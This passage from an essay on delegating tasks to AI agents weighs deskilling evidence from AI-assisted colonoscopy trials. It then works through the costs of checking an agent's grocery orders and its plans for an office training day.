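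*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but most of that rise disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

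Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when they did badly without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may have had little to lose, since they found no more growths with AI than without it and so may not have relied on it much. The trial also can't rule out a small loss, and it counted growths by size, which is less established than counting adenomas.

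These studies concern a visual skill that takes years to learn, and nobody has shown that delegating errands makes people worse at noticing that a car is missing. But even a modest loss of skill would matter to someone who checks an agent's work. Suppose 30 of 1,000 plans are wrong and the office manager catches 80% of those. She misses 6. If her catch rate fell by a fifth, to 64%, she would miss about 11. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about the same proportion.

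Someone who hands a whole task to an agent may be more likely to lose knowledge than skill. If they no longer order the supplies, they won't know what is in the cupboard, so they are less likely to notice an absurd order. Doing the task themselves every few weeks would keep that knowledge fresh and show them how their work compares with the agent's. Nobody seems to have tested how often they would need to do this.

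### A grocery order and a training day

A father wants an agent to order his family's groceries every week, a task that needs little judgement. One of his children has a serious nut allergy. The father can read through the basket in four minutes and change the order until the shop packs it. Writing down what the family eats takes some time, but he has to do it only once.

Suppose each weekly order has 40 items and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. About a third of orders will contain a mistake, with an average of 0.4 mistakes per order. If a typical mistake, such as the wrong size of milk, costs the customer $4, accepting every order unchecked costs him an average of $1.60 a week. Doing the shopping himself takes half an hour, or $9 of his time at $18 an hour. Reading the whole basket costs $1.20 of his time and saves $1.28 if he catches 80% of the mistakes, so checking for ordinary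 mistakes makes little difference.

A mistake about nuts, however, could kill his child, so he should not rely on an instruction in the agent's settings to prevent one. If the shop's website allows it, he can restrict the agent to products whose labels he has read. Otherwise, he can read the label of anything new before he pays. He should also check the delivery time, since someone has to be at home to take the food in. These two checks take about a minute, and he doesn't need to check the milk.

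The office manager wants an agent to arrange a training day in another city for 12 colleagues. It has to find a room, order lunch, book trains and tell everyone where to go. She could do this herself in ten hours, which would cost $180 at the same hourly rate. The room deposit is not refundable. She has no list of the constraints yet because the task is new, and many of them are specific to her colleagues.

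Suppose the task takes 50 steps at 99% each, so there is about a 39% chance that something goes wrong, and suppose that this would cost the firm $600. Using the same cost comparison as for single answers, she can work out three options:

- **Do it herself.** This costs $180, if she makes no mistakes.
- **Hand over everything.** An hour of instructions costs $18, and errors cost an average of $237. The total is $255.
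- **Approve the lasting steps.** Instructions and checks take two and a half hours, or $45. If she catches 80% of the errors and each takes $30 to put right, the total is about $102.

The third option is the cheapest, but it depends on how good her checks are. If she caught fewer than about 45% of the errors, she would do better to arrange the day herself. Before the agent pays the deposit, she should check the plan as a whole and not just approve each item. If she pictures the day from the first train to the last, she may notice that the group arrives at 9.40 for a session that starts at 9.00, or that the room is up two flights of stairs and one colleague uses a wheelchair.

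If the training day goes well, she can reuse her list of constraints and spend less time planning the next one. She might also let the agent book refundable train tickets without asking. But she should keep approving the room booking for now, because even three successful training days in a row would not rule out a 60% failure rate.
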